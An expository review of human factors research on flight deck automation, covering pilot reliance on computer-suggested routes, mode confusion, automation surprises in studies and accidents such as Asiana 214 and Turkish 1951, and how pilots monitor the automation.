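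Yet controllers also intervened in nearly 60 percent of the cases where crews were rated outstanding in the descent, approach and landing phase. The best crews had anticipated the change, briefed more than the procedures required and switched to a suitable mode. The weaker crews often left the automation to continue along a path that no longer suited the clearance. The sample left out crews with average ratings, so it cannot show how a typical crew handles a change.

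A runway change is particularly awkward because it can affect the whole departure or arrival. Crews often load a likely runway at the gate. If the controller then assigns a different one during taxi, it is a late change for the crew, even though it is the controller's first assignment. In the reports, some crews forgot to update the computer, and others selected the wrong procedure or lost altitude restrictions while updating it. A few entered everything correctly and then intervened by mistake. In one of the accidents, the crew accepted a controller's offer of another runway without enough time to prepare the approach.

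Pilots can refuse a clearance, but the group found that time pressure and reluctance to question controllers contributed to entry errors. It recommended that airlines encourage crews to answer "unable" when appropriate. This gives crews time to check their entries, but it reduces the flexibility that controllers need to keep traffic moving.

Sending the plan directly from the airline to the FMS removes much of the typing, but pilots lose some of their feel for the numbers because they no longer work them out. Airlines told the group they were looking for quick checks that would expose a gross error in such data. When a plan arrives this way, the pilot's task is mainly to judge a plan that someone else has made, as it is when a computer plans the route.

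### When the computer suggests a poor plan

*Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) describes an experiment on how a computer's suggestion affects the pilot's own planning. The 30 airline pilots who took part averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. They had a map with current weather, a one-hour forecast and up to four routes to compare. Each used one of three versions of the software, chosen at random, to solve four problems while thinking aloud.

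In the sketching version, pilots drew routes by clicking on waypoints, and the computer worked out altitudes, fuel and arrival time. The on-request version could also find the shortest route within limits that the pilot set for turbulence and rain. In the automatic version, a suggested route that avoided all forecast turbulence and rain was on the screen from the start, but pilots could still sketch routes or request others. All three versions used management by consent.

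An important weakness of the computer was that it treated the forecast as certain. In the third problem, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, it therefore suggested an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms that might grow together. A western route was safer but had some moderate turbulence near the end. The table compares the results with those of the first problem, in which the computer's route passed close to a storm but was acceptable.

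| Version | First problem: chose the computer's route | Third problem: chose the poor eastern route |
|---|---|---|
| Sketching | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| On-request | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Automatic | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

(The pilots who only sketched never saw the computer's routes, so their figures count those who arrived at the same route themselves.)

In *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a report on the same experiment, Smith, McCoy and colleagues wrote that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan, but the numbers were four pilots and one. If the design had made no difference, random assignment alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 30 percent of the time. The first problem provides much stronger evidence that the software influenced pilots' choices, because chance would produce the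 difference found there less than once in 200 experiments. But the route most pilots accepted in that problem was reasonable. The experiment therefore shows clearly that the form of assistance changed pilots' plans, but only suggests that it made the plans worse.

The order of the problems may also have mattered. Every pilot did them in the same order, and the computer's first two suggestions were good, which gave pilots some reason to rely on the third.

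### Why the pilots accepted it

The pilots with the automatic version did not simply press "accept". In the third problem, nine of the ten explored in detail more than one way round the weather, compared with five of those who only sketched. Their behaviour supports the view of Layton and colleagues that labels such as automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, are too shallow an explanation to guide a designer.

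Several pilots worked out the western route, saw the turbulence near its end and rejected it for that reason alone. They then went back to the computer's suggestion because they could see no other option, without considering what would happen if the storms on either side of it moved. They treated the suggestion as the default and judged it less strictly than the alternative. One pilot who chose the suggested route said afterwards that he would have preferred the western one.

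Drawing a route encouraged pilots to think about the forecast. In the first problem, those who drew their own route had to choose each leg in turn, so they zoomed in and saw how close one leg came to the storm. Six of the ten took a wider route in case the forecast was wrong. Most pilots who received a complete route looked at it on the national map, where it appeared clear of the weather.

But sketching did not guarantee a good decision. The one sketching pilot who chose the eastern route in the third problem built it by picking the waypoint that looked better at each step, and never compared the whole route with a western one. He too said later that west was clearly better.

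### Remedies and what they cost

One remedy is to have pilots make their own plan before they see the computer's. The sketching version comes closest to testing this, and some pilots who used it chose poor routes. In the second problem, four of the ten pilots who sketched went south around a storm, into headwinds, which used about 3 percent more fuel and took about eight minutes longer than the northern route. Three pilots in the group had never looked at the winds. In the third problem, one went all the way around the eastern side of the storms and used 24 percent more fuel than the western route required. Planning by hand also takes time, which a crew may not have in an emergency.

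However, the sketching version never showed pilots the computer's plan. A system could have the pilot sketch a route first and then display its own, so that the pilot thinks about the weather and still benefits from the computer's search. The experiment did not test this arrangement, so it doesn't show whether pilots would revise a poor first route or keep it.

Layton and colleagues proposed that the computer offer several plans, such as its best route on each side of a storm. Pilots would then have to look at the weather to choose between them. The researchers warned that people might focus on the options offered and miss a better one, or fail to notice that one of those offered was bad.

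The computer could also criticise a plan instead of proposing one, for example by warning that a route passes too close to a developing storm. This leaves the planning with the pilot, but the designer has to anticipate the mistakes the pilot might make. The computer would also have to allow for errors in the forecast, which this planner could not do. The researchers had themselves failed to predict that pilots who sketched would take a wider route in the first problem, and they admitted that, like many of the pilots, they had overlooked the uncertainty in the weather.

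Some choices contain no clear error for a critic to find. In the fourth problem, the shortest route around an isolated storm was to the north, but the storm was slowly moving that way. A third of the pilots went south to stay clear of it, which took about 2 percent more fuel and three extra minutes. Seventeen took the northern route, and three stayed on the original one. Layton and colleagues saw no objective way to say who was right, and argued that pilots should always be able to build their own plan.

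## Mode confusion and automation surprises

Pilots may be wrong about what the automation will do next even when the flight plan they approved contains no errors. Mode confusion is a wrong belief about which mode is active or what that mode will do. An automation surprise occurs when the automation does something its supervisor did not expect, or fails to do something the supervisor expected. Mode confusion can last an hour without causing a surprise, because the wrong belief may not matter until the aircraft should begin its descent. Surprises can also have other causes, such as a failed sensor.

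According to Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, a surprise begins when the crew expects the automation to do something other than what it is set up to do. Crews usually notice the mismatch from the aircraft's odd behaviour, such as flying through an altitude without levelling off, rather than from the displays, and by then they may have little time to recover. Woods and Sarter found the danger greatest when the automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the pilot's mental model is incomplete and the displays give weak feedback.

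### Where surprises come from

Some automation surprises begin with a mode change that nobody commanded. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, collected reports of Boeing 737-300s that left vertical speed mode automatically because the airspeed was too far from its target. The aircraft then held airspeed instead of vertical speed, and its rate of climb or descent could change sharply.

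A similar change contributed to the crash of an Airbus A320 short of the runway at Bangalore in 1990. The A320's open descent mode idles the engines, and a pilot normally engages it by selecting a lower altitude and pulling a knob. But if the aircraft is levelling off at its target altitude, selecting a lower one engages open descent even if the pilot does not pull the knob. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot did not realise the aircraft was within 200 feet of its earlier target, and so had no reason to look for a mode change. The crew discovered what had happened about ten seconds before impact, too late for the engines to recover from idle.

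Surprises also arise when the automation holds two targets for the same quantity. On the 737-300, when a crew reduced the cruise speed on the cruise page of the flight management system (FMS), the computer did not copy the new speed to the descent page. If the old descent speed was higher, the aircraft accelerated at the top of descent, although the pilots expected it to slow down. The altitude set on the mode control panel can conflict with the FMS's planned altitudes in the same way. Sarter and Woods found that pilots thought of the mode control panel and the FMS keyboard as separate systems, although engineers had designed them as one.

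Another cause is the use of one name or control for several behaviours. Vertical navigation, for example, includes both a path mode and a speed mode. On one airliner, pilots entered either a vertical speed or a flight path angle in the same window, depending on the display mode, and an entry of 2,500 feet a minute looked much like one of 2.5 degrees. At a ground speed of 140 knots, a 2.5-degree descent is about 620 feet a minute, so a pilot who wanted that angle but left the display in vertical speed mode would descend about four times as fast as intended.

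A fault is also easy to miss when its only sign is that something disappears. If a 737-300 above 1,500 feet lost the radio signal for the glide path, the glide path indicator and the flight director bars, which show the pilot how to steer, vanished from the main flight display. The aircraft kept descending at its current rate. When Sarter and Woods simulated this failure at about 3,000 feet, some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking directly at that display. An aircraft descending at 700 feet a minute would reach the ground from 3,000 feet above it in a little over four minutes.

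### The Sarter and Woods studies

Much of this evidence comes from a survey, a set of training observations and a simulator experiment. For the survey, Sarter and Woods asked 887 pilots who flew the 737-300 for one airline to describe surprises and features they did not understand. The 135 who replied sent 38 reports about the logic and calculations of vertical navigation (VNAV). In 25 of these, pilots could not picture the path the computer had calculated, and in nine the aircraft had failed to start down at the top of descent. Another 28 reports concerned uncommanded mode changes, and 54 concerned data entry. Many of the data entry problems arose because the airline was using three versions of the FMS software that required different formats.

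Of the pilots who replied, 45 percent agreed that there were modes and features they still did not understand. Among those who had never flown a computerised cockpit before, 54 percent agreed, compared with 11 percent of the 19 who had.

These numbers do not show how common surprises were. About 85 percent of the pilots did not reply, and those with a surprise to report were probably more likely to reply. Sarter and Woods also asked each pilot for as many examples as possible, so a few pilots could have supplied many of the reports. The survey is much better evidence of the kinds of surprise that occurred. Sarter and Woods saw similar difficulties when they watched ten crews learning to fly the 737-300.

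They then built a one-hour simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco around the problems they had found. Of the twenty pilots who flew it, fourteen had an average of about 1,000 hours in computerised cockpits and six were finishing their training. Most pilots handled routine tasks, such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern, without difficulty.

Just before take-off, the experimenters asked each pilot how to abandon the take-off at 40 knots with the autothrottle on. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle drives the thrust levers towards take-off power, so if the pilot pulls them back without disconnecting it, they move forward again. Sixteen of the 20 pilots described closing the throttles, applying reverse thrust and braking, but did not mention disconnecting the autothrottle. When asked directly about this step, three of them realised they had missed it. Of the four who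 included it at once, one did so because he thought it was standard procedure, but he did not know why it mattered.

After the aircraft had captured the approach path, the pilots had to explain how they would leave approach mode if a controller suddenly told them to turn and change altitude. Three pilots knew all three methods, seven knew none, and another seven named at least one method that would work and one that would not. In an emergency, a pilot who tried the wrong method first would lose time. One pilot said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Sarter and Woods concluded that some pilots overestimated their knowledge.

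Experience helped with some tasks. Five of the six pilots in training forgot at least once to engage the mode that would use a new target they had entered. Only two of the 14 experienced pilots made this mistake, once each. But experienced pilots also missed the autothrottle step, perhaps because they rarely abandon a take-off at low speed and so have little chance to learn from doing it.

The experiment has several limits. The pilots were volunteers, and even if they had been a random sample, 16 out of 20 would be consistent with a true share of about 56 to 94 percent. They used a part-task trainer, a simulator built for practising with the FMS, with no motion or outside view. Each flew with an instructor instead of an ordinary colleague. The question about the aborted take-off tested only what pilots said they would do. Some argued afterwards that they would have held the levers back by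 hand, though Sarter and Woods doubted that pilots who did not expect the levers to move would hold them back in time. Because the researchers chose situations that had already caused trouble, the failure rates cannot be applied to ordinary flights.

Sarter and Woods later studied the more highly automated A320 by collecting pilots' accounts of surprises and observing crews in a full-mission simulation. They found that mode errors still occurred. The crews seemed to have more opportunities to intervene too late or not at all, possibly because the A320's automation did more by itself and its functions were more closely linked. A confused pilot using simpler equipment usually has to do something wrong to cause trouble, but when the automation can carry out a long series of actions alone, trouble may also follow if the pilot does nothing.

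### A descent that did not begin

One incident from the 737-300 survey shows how a small gap between what the crew believes and what the automation is doing can grow. The crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but a controller told them to level off at 29,000. They did so without changing the cruise altitude in the FMS. The table compares the automation's state with what the crew probably believed, as inferred from the pilots' brief account.

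| Moment | Aircraft and automation | What the crew probably believed |
|---|---|---|
| Levelling off early | The aircraft is at 29,000 feet, but the FMS cruise altitude is still 31,000 | The computer's plan matches the flight |
| Approaching the top of descent | Autopilot, autothrottle and VNAV are engaged, and the display shows where the descent should start | The aircraft will start down there by itself |
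| Passing that point | The aircraft stays level, and its speed starts to fall from 280 knots | The descent is about to begin |
| Some time later | The aircraft is still level, and its speed has reached 190 knots | Something is wrong, but the cause is unclear |
| After the crew starts the descent | The FMS commands 6,000 feet a minute to get back to the path, and the speed rises to the maximum limit | The problem is solved, until the steep descent surprises them too |

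The crew could have named every engaged mode correctly and still been surprised, because they had missed a condition that VNAV required before it would start the descent. The display made the mistake harder to detect by showing a top of descent, which implied that the aircraft would descend there. The recovery was about three times as steep as a typical descent and triggered an air traffic control alert.

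The crew could have updated the cruise altitude, but the computer also had the information it needed to detect the mismatch, since the aircraft had been flying level 2,000 feet below the planned altitude.

### Comparing the machine with the pilot's model

Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann, and separately John Rushby, turned this sort of comparison into a formal method in the early 2000s. They model the automation as a state machine, a list of states with rules for which state follows each event, and the pilot's understanding as a second state machine. The two machines start in matching states and receive the same events, such as a turn of a knob or the aircraft's arrival near an altitude. Confusion is possible wherever the pilot's model predicts something different from what the automation does.

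*Flight management occurrence involving Embraer E190, VH-UYN* (Australian Transport Safety Bureau, 2024) describes an incident near Alice Springs in August 2023 that illustrates this logic. The crew had accepted a shortcut that left them too high. The autopilot was in flight level change mode, so when the crew extended the speedbrakes and landing gear, it lowered the nose to maintain speed.

The mode then changed to flight path angle, which holds the aircraft's current angle unless the pilot sets another. The ATSB concluded that the pilot flying had selected it by accident, and neither pilot noticed. The aircraft was soon descending at more than 3,000 feet a minute. The autopilot had begun to level off at the selected altitude of 3,300 feet when the pilot, trying to slow the descent, selected about 5,000. This cancelled the levelling off, and the steep descent resumed. Selecting 8,800 feet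 had no effect. The other pilot was looking outside at the terrain and did not see the mode. About 1,500 feet above the ground, the crew disconnected the autopilot and pulled up.

The crew had originally engaged flight level change, which can climb or descend to the selected altitude, so choosing a higher altitude would have made sense in that mode. The next table reduces the logic of the flight path angle mode to three rules and compares them with two hypothetical versions of a pilot's understanding.

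| Aircraft's state | Event | What the autopilot does | Pilot model A | Pilot model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descending at a fixed angle | It nears the selected altitude | Starts to level off | Starts to level off | Starts to level off |
| Descending at a fixed angle | The pilot selects a higher altitude | Keeps descending | Climbs | Keeps descending |
| Levelling off | The pilot selects a higher altitude | Resumes the descent | Climbs | Continues to level off |

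Model A fails after one event. If the pilot selects a higher altitude during the descent, the model predicts a climb, but the aircraft keeps descending. An instructor might correct this by teaching model B, which predicts this case correctly but fails after two events, when the aircraft nears the selected altitude and the pilot then selects a higher one. To predict both cases, the pilot also has to know that changing the selected altitude cancels a level-off that has already begun.

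A person can check three rules by hand, but a real autopilot has too many combinations of states. A model checker is a program that explores every combination of states the two models can reach and prints a sequence of events that leads to a mismatch. Rushby applied one to the autopilot of the McDonnell Douglas MD-88 and found a sequence in which a pilot's action cancels an altitude capture, much as happened at Alice Springs. Such a result can help designers change the logic and airlines correct their training.

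Degani and Heymann also looked for less obvious mismatches, in which either the machine allows a mode change that is missing from the pilot's model, or the model includes one that the machine will not make. The pilots who thought they could leave approach mode by pressing its button again are an example of the second kind.

Model checking cannot establish what pilots believe. Rushby suggested taking the pilot's model from training materials, from experts or from a simple requirement that the automation behave consistently. Any such model is an assumption, and a search that finds no mismatch shows only that the assumed model is adequate. The method also cannot show how often a dangerous sequence occurs or whether a pilot will see the mode annunciation. Some pilots in the Sarter and Woods experiment could recite a rule but did not apply it when needed, and a simple state machine cannot distinguish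 them from pilots who did apply it.

In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked 89 airline pilots to explain why an aircraft that was about to level off did not do so after the pilot selected a new altitude. Forty-nine percent gave only acceptable explanations, and 42 percent gave no acceptable ones.

### Turkish Airlines 1951 and Asiana 214

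In two fatal accidents, the automation reduced thrust or stopped controlling it while the crew expected it to maintain a safe speed. Turkish Airlines flight 1951, a Boeing 737-800, crashed on approach to Amsterdam in February 2009, killing nine people. The Dutch Safety Board traced the sequence of events to a faulty radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground. The altimeter read minus eight feet while the aircraft was still well above the ground. The autothrottle used this reading and switched to the mode that closes the throttles for touchdown. The autopilot used the other, working altimeter, so it kept raising the nose to stay on the glide path as the aircraft slowed.

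The display showed "RETARD", but this also appears when the autothrottle closes the throttles for an ordinary descent. The aircraft had joined the glide path from above and needed to lose both height and speed, so idle thrust looked normal at first. The crew did not react to the falling speed until they got a warning of an approaching stall at about 460 feet. The first officer pushed the thrust levers forward, but the autothrottle was still engaged and closed them again. Much the same would have happened to the 16 pilots who, when asked how they would abort a take-off, left the autothrottle connected.

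Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777, hit the seawall in front of the runway at San Francisco in July 2013, and three people died. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the aircraft was high on the approach when the pilot flying selected the flight level change mode, apparently to descend faster. But the altitude on the panel was set to 3,000 feet for a possible go-around. The aircraft was below that altitude, so the automation began a climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers to idle. This put the autothrottle into a hold mode, in which it no longer moved the levers to control the speed.

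The pilot believed that the autothrottle would still prevent the aircraft from getting too slow. The target speed was 137 knots, but the aircraft slowed to 103. The safety board attributed the accident mainly to the crew's handling of the descent, the unintended loss of automatic speed control and poor monitoring of airspeed. It found that the complexity of the automation, and its inadequate description in Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training, also contributed.

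A sensor failed at Amsterdam, while the equipment at San Francisco worked as Boeing had designed it. In both accidents, however, the airspeed indicator showed the speed falling well before impact, and a pilot who watched it could have recovered without understanding the autothrottle. Mode confusion explains why the crews did not expect the aircraft to slow down, but it doesn't fully explain why they failed to notice.

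### The right turn at Cairns

An Australian case involved an automation surprise without obvious mode confusion. On the evening of 24 July 2025, an Alliance Airlines Embraer 190 took off from Cairns, which is largely surrounded by high terrain. The departure procedure required an early left turn onto a track of 030 degrees. The position of that track over the ground depended on where the aircraft began its turn and how tightly it turned.

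The ATSB's *Landing gear overspeed involving Embraer E190, VH-A2T* (2026) explains why the aircraft turned towards high terrain. The FMS should have updated the position of the track until the turn began, but according to Honeywell, which made the avionics, it apparently fixed the position too early. The first officer turned more tightly than the FMS had calculated, so the aircraft was left of the stored track when it reached 030 degrees. The flight director then commanded a right turn, and when the first officer engaged the autopilot in lateral navigation mode, the aircraft followed that command towards the terrain. The captain noticed, and the first officer selected heading mode twelve seconds after engaging the autopilot and turned back.

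The pilots had an indication of what would happen, because the flight director was still commanding a right turn when they engaged the autopilot. Nothing in the ATSB's account suggests they were wrong about the active mode, but they did not know that the computer had stored the track in the wrong place. On two earlier flights, the same aircraft had stored the track too far out, but those crews followed the flight director onto that track, so the fault did not cause an unexpected turn.

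During the take-off, the captain had called out the slow pitch rate at about the time he would normally have confirmed that the aircraft was climbing, and the crew forgot to raise the landing gear. The unexpected turn then kept their attention on the aircraft's track, which delayed their discovery of the mistake. When the captain noticed the noise, he retracted the gear without checking the speed, and the aircraft reached 252 knots, 17 knots above the limit, before the gear was up.

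### How common surprises are

Counts of mode confusion and automation surprises depend heavily on how people label events. The ATSB's title for the Cairns report mentions only the landing gear, so anyone counting automation surprises by title would miss it. The ATSB gave its Alice Springs report an equally general title, but FlightGlobal, a trade publication, attributed that event to mode confusion.

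The most widely quoted figures come from the 2013 report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group. According to Avi-Go's *Automation Surprise*, a trade-press summary, automation-related surprise played a part in 23 percent of the accidents and 45 percent of the incidents the group reviewed, and incorrect mode selection featured in 27 percent of the accidents. If these percentages refer to the group's 26 accidents and 20 major incidents, surprise played a part in six accidents and nine incidents, and incorrect mode selection featured in seven accidents. Because the percentages cover only accidents and incidents, they do not give the chance of a surprise on a normal flight. The group's work is also not fully independent of the earlier studies, since both Sarter and Woods were members.

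Avi-Go also describes a survey by Joris Field in which 145 airline pilots reported an average of two mode confusion events a year, most often with VNAV. For a pilot who makes 400 flights a year, that is about one event in every 200 flights. The estimate is rough because pilots can report only the confusion they eventually noticed, few people remember a year of minor events accurately, and the summary gives no details of how Field chose the pilots.

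Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, searched the 2012 airline reports in the US database of voluntary safety reports for terms related to automation. They found 558 reports, of which 234 described a surprise caused by the automatic flight system. More than half of these surprises occurred during arrival and approach, and only 13 percent during cruise. In 149 cases, the aircraft's speed or position had changed substantially before the crew noticed. Air traffic controllers were the first to notice 63 percent of the deviations from course.

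These percentages may exaggerate how often crews miss a surprise, because pilots have more reason to report an event that a controller has already seen. The database also has no count of flights without surprises, so it cannot be used to calculate a rate. Still, the survey and the safety reports, gathered about twenty years after the work on the 737-300, both suggest that surprises remain familiar in airline flying. Very few end in an accident. The PARC/CAST group noted that the accident rate in 2013 was the lowest it had ever been.

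### Bad design, thin knowledge or ordinary error

When Woods and Sarter discussed these problems with designers, some replied that the system had "performed as designed" and that crews had behaved erratically. Others said that customers had asked for the features, or that cost and compatibility with older aircraft had limited their choices. Woods and Sarter accepted that some of these pressures were real, but they described surprises as a breakdown in coordination between people and machines, rather than as the fault of either the pilots or automation in general.

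Designers are often right that the automation worked as programmed, but this does not establish whether a trained pilot could reasonably have predicted what it would do. The Embraer at Alice Springs and the 737 that stayed at 29,000 feet, for example, both followed their programmed logic. The idea of a coordination breakdown can describe almost any accident in which a person uses a machine. It becomes useful when it leads to a specific change that someone can test, such as a warning that the cruise altitude in the computer is out of date.

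There is good evidence that many pilots have limited knowledge of the automation. Mauro and colleagues asked pilots to explain five automation surprises, and the share who gave only acceptable explanations fell as the automation became more complex.

| Surprise to explain | Pilots who gave only acceptable explanations |
|---|---|
| The aircraft flies through the runway's radio beam after a sharp turn | 83 percent |
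| The aircraft begins to level off, but a new altitude selection cancels it | 49 percent |
| The aircraft ignores a heading selected just after take-off | 48 percent |
| The aircraft does not join the approach after a runway change | 29 percent |
| The aircraft misses altitude restrictions in a VNAV descent | 21 percent |

Success was unrelated to rank, flying hours or experience with automation. This suggests that pilots do not learn the harder parts of the logic just by using it, probably because the aircraft usually behaves as expected and the calculations are hidden. But answering a written question is different from flying, and a pilot who cannot explain a missed altitude restriction may still notice it and extend the speedbrakes. Some scenarios also may not have applied to the aircraft a pilot flew.

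The share of automation surprises attributed to pilot error depends on whether the count includes mistakes pilots made while responding to an outside event. Trippe and Mauro could identify what led to the surprise in 213 cases. Pilots' mistakes in operating the automation were involved in 140 of these, or about two-thirds. In 73 of the 140, the pilots were trying to follow a controller's instruction, and in about 28 they were dealing with an equipment problem. The remaining 39 or so, about 18 percent of the 213, began with a pilot's mistake and had no outside trigger.

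All three explanations fit some of the evidence, and many events need more than one. The pilots who forgot to disconnect the autothrottle mostly lacked knowledge. At Alice Springs, pressing the wrong button was an ordinary slip, but the mode was designed so that a reasonable attempt to stop the descent could make it continue. The turn at Cairns came mainly from the software, since knowing the modes better would not have helped the crew recognize that the track was in the wrong place.

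Changing the design seems the best first step when a surprise comes from a fault or from behavior that serves no purpose. Alliance has upgraded all its Embraer 190s to software that keeps updating the track during the turn, which should prevent a repeat of the Cairns incident without relying on every pilot to remember a warning. Other surprises, such as those caused by the rule that VNAV may not cross the altitude set on the panel, are harder to remove because the logic behind them also protects the aircraft.

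## Why people miss what automation is doing

In the Amsterdam and San Francisco accidents, displays in front of both pilots showed the falling airspeed. To use that information, a pilot has to look at the right display, notice what has changed, understand what the change will do to the flight, and then act or tell the other pilot. Monitoring can fail at any of these steps, and the remedy depends on which step failed. A better scanning habit may help a pilot who never looks at the mode annunciation, but not one who reads it and doesn't know what the mode does.

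### Northwest 188

On 21 October 2009, Northwest Airlines flight 188, an Airbus A320 carrying 144 passengers from San Diego to Minneapolis, flew more than 100 miles past its destination. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the pilots were out of contact with controllers for about an hour and 17 minutes. They had their laptops out and were discussing the airline's new crew scheduling system. They realised what had happened when a flight attendant called to ask about the arrival time, then turned back and landed safely.

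The automation worked correctly throughout. The autopilot held 37,000 feet and followed the stored route. The aircraft stayed level at the top of descent because an A320 does not start down until a pilot commands it. Without an autopilot, the pilots could not have ignored the controls for 77 minutes, because the aircraft would soon have drifted off its heading or altitude. Reliable automation prevents the deviations that would otherwise remind pilots to monitor the aircraft.

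Few crews stop monitoring altogether. More often, pilots keep looking at the instruments but rarely at the one that would reveal the problem.

### Where pilots look

In the early 2000s, Christopher Wickens and colleagues developed the SEEV model to predict where people look when several displays compete for attention. The name stands for salience, effort, expectancy and value. In its simplest form,

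tendency to look at a display = salience − effort + expectancy + value,

with a weight on each term. Salience is how strongly the display catches the eye, for example by flashing. Effort is the cost of looking there, which grows with the distance the eyes and head have to move. Expectancy reflects how often the person expects something new on the display, and value reflects how much that information matters. An ideal monitor would consider only expectancy and value, so salience and effort help to explain why real people look in the wrong places.

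Some versions of the model multiply expectancy by value. The table shows this calculation for a quiet cruise, using invented numbers and leaving out salience and effort.

| Display | Changes the pilot expects per hour | Value | Expectancy × value | Share of looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airspeed, altitude and attitude | 60 | 2 | 120 | 60% |
| Map | 28 | 2 | 56 | 28% |
| Engines and fuel | 7 | 3 | 21 | 10.5% |
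| Mode annunciation | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1.5% |

If the pilot looks at these displays 20 times a minute, the model predicts only 18 looks an hour at the mode annunciation, or one every 200 seconds, even though no other display has a higher value.

FAA guidance suggests that displays highlight a newly engaged mode briefly, such as for ten seconds. A pilot who checks the display every 200 seconds has only a 5 percent chance of looking during those ten seconds, unless the highlight attracts attention. Highlights often attract attention, but not reliably. *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008) quotes Boeing research showing that pilots missed 30 to 40 percent of mode changes, even though a green box appeared around the new mode.

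Pilots should look more often when they expect more changes. If the pilot in the example expects 12 mode changes an hour during a descent and the other values in the table stay the same, the model predicts a look every 19 seconds. However, expectancy depends on how often the pilot believes the mode changes, and that belief may be wrong. A pilot who doesn't know that the autopilot can leave vertical speed mode by itself has little reason to check for that change.

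Rosenkrans describes a 1995 simulator experiment that fits this explanation. The researchers triggered vertical mode changes that the pilots had not commanded, and the display showed each one normally. Eleven of the 12 pilots strayed significantly from the intended flight path.

SEEV is most convincing when researchers set the ratings before they record anyone's gaze. If they adjust the weights afterwards, the model can fit many patterns of looking. It predicts only the average share of looks each display gets, so it cannot show whether a pilot will look when a mode changes.

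### Looking without understanding

Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) recorded the gaze of 20 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines each flew for about an hour from San Francisco to Los Angeles, while the pilot in the other seat acted as an experimenter (Mumaw, 2000, *What's it doing now?*).

The researchers planted events that tested monitoring in different ways. A runway change deleted the take-off speeds and altered an altitude restriction. Controllers' instructions took the aircraft off its planned path, so the pilot had to re-engage lateral and vertical navigation. The display showed false mode annunciations. Near the end of the flight, the glide path signal failed, and the only indication was a missing symbol. After the flight, the pilots took a test on how the modes work.

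The pilots looked at basic flight information, such as speed and altitude, far more than at the mode annunciations. They often failed to verify a mode they had selected or to notice one that changed automatically.

One planted event separates looking from understanding particularly well. During the cruise, the aircraft was in a mode called VNAV ALT, which would keep it level at the top of descent. To descend on schedule, the pilot had to change to VNAV path. Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, give the results:

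| Before the top of descent, the pilot | Number of pilots |
|---|---|
| Made sure that VNAV path was engaged | 4 |
| Looked at the VNAV ALT annunciation but did not change the mode | 9 |
| Did neither | 7 |

Nine of the 16 pilots who left the aircraft in the wrong mode had looked at the annunciation, so better scanning alone could have helped at most the other seven. Some of the nine may not have registered which VNAV mode was shown, and others may have read it correctly without knowing what it meant for the descent. Many of the pilots whose aircraft stayed level were surprised and could not explain why it had. With only 20 pilots, the percentages are imprecise, but the experiment clearly shows that looking at the annunciation does not ensure that a pilot will correct the wrong mode.

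The Flight Safety Foundation advises that pilots should always be able to answer three questions: what they told the aircraft to do, whether it is doing it, and what they planned for it to do next. A pilot in VNAV ALT could answer the first two correctly, since the aircraft was holding its cruise altitude as intended, and would notice the problem only by asking the third.

People can also look straight at something without noticing it. Mumaw and Billman cite an experiment in which almost half of the viewers following one part of the action in a video failed to see a person in a gorilla suit walk through the scene. In the cockpit, a pilot who expects the flaps to be extended may look at an indicator that shows them retracted and still see what they expect. They give the example of Spanair flight 5022, which crashed in Madrid in 2008 after the crew tried to take off with the flaps retracted.

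Gaze records can also make pilots seem less aware than they are, because a pilot may detect a moving airspeed scale in peripheral vision. Mumaw and Billman therefore recommend combining eye tracking with evidence of what pilots say, know and do. They suggest that the right control action may be the best single measure, because a pilot who takes it has probably completed the earlier steps.

### Long watches and wandering minds

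During the Second World War, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying why radar operators missed signals late in a watch. His volunteers watched a pointer that moved in small steps and occasionally made a double jump. They missed more of the double jumps after the first half hour. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. According to Mumaw and Billman, it can appear after as little as 15 minutes, and sustained attention is tiring and stressful even when little is happening.

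People may report fewer signals over time partly because they become more cautious, rather than because their perception gets worse. A watcher who sees few signals learns that they are rare and may want stronger evidence before reporting one. This matters for design because a break may restore a tired person's attention, while someone who no longer expects a signal may need practice with more of them.

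Vigilance experiments resemble a quiet cruise more than a busy arrival. Participants usually have one dull task, watching for a faint signal, whereas a mode annunciation is easy to read but competes with many other tasks for the crew's attention. Most of the automation surprises that Trippe and Mauro counted came during arrival and approach, so the vigilance decrement probably explains few of them, although crews also have more mode changes to miss in those phases.

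Pilots may also look at the instruments while thinking about something else. Stephen Casner and Jonathan Schooler studied this with 18 experienced pilots, who flew an arrival into New York's Kennedy airport in a 747-400 simulator (Werfelman, 2014, *What Were They Thinking*). Every two minutes, a researcher asked the pilot flying whether they were thinking about the immediate task, another part of the flight, or something unrelated. Each pilot answered eight times, for a total of 144 answers.

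Pilots reported unrelated thoughts in about 30 percent of the answers (roughly 43 of the 144). Earlier studies had found a similar share in everyday life. When pilots used VNAV, they thought less about the immediate task and more about the rest of the flight, as supporters of automation would hope. But when the flight was going well and they were not entering anything into the automation, they thought more often about unrelated things. Pilots who had trouble meeting the altitude and speed restrictions thought more about the immediate task.

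The pilots chose how much automation to use, so the experiment cannot show that VNAV itself changed their thoughts. They may have been more likely to use it when they were already ahead of their work. A researcher behind them also asked about their thoughts every two minutes, which may have kept their minds on the flight more than usual.

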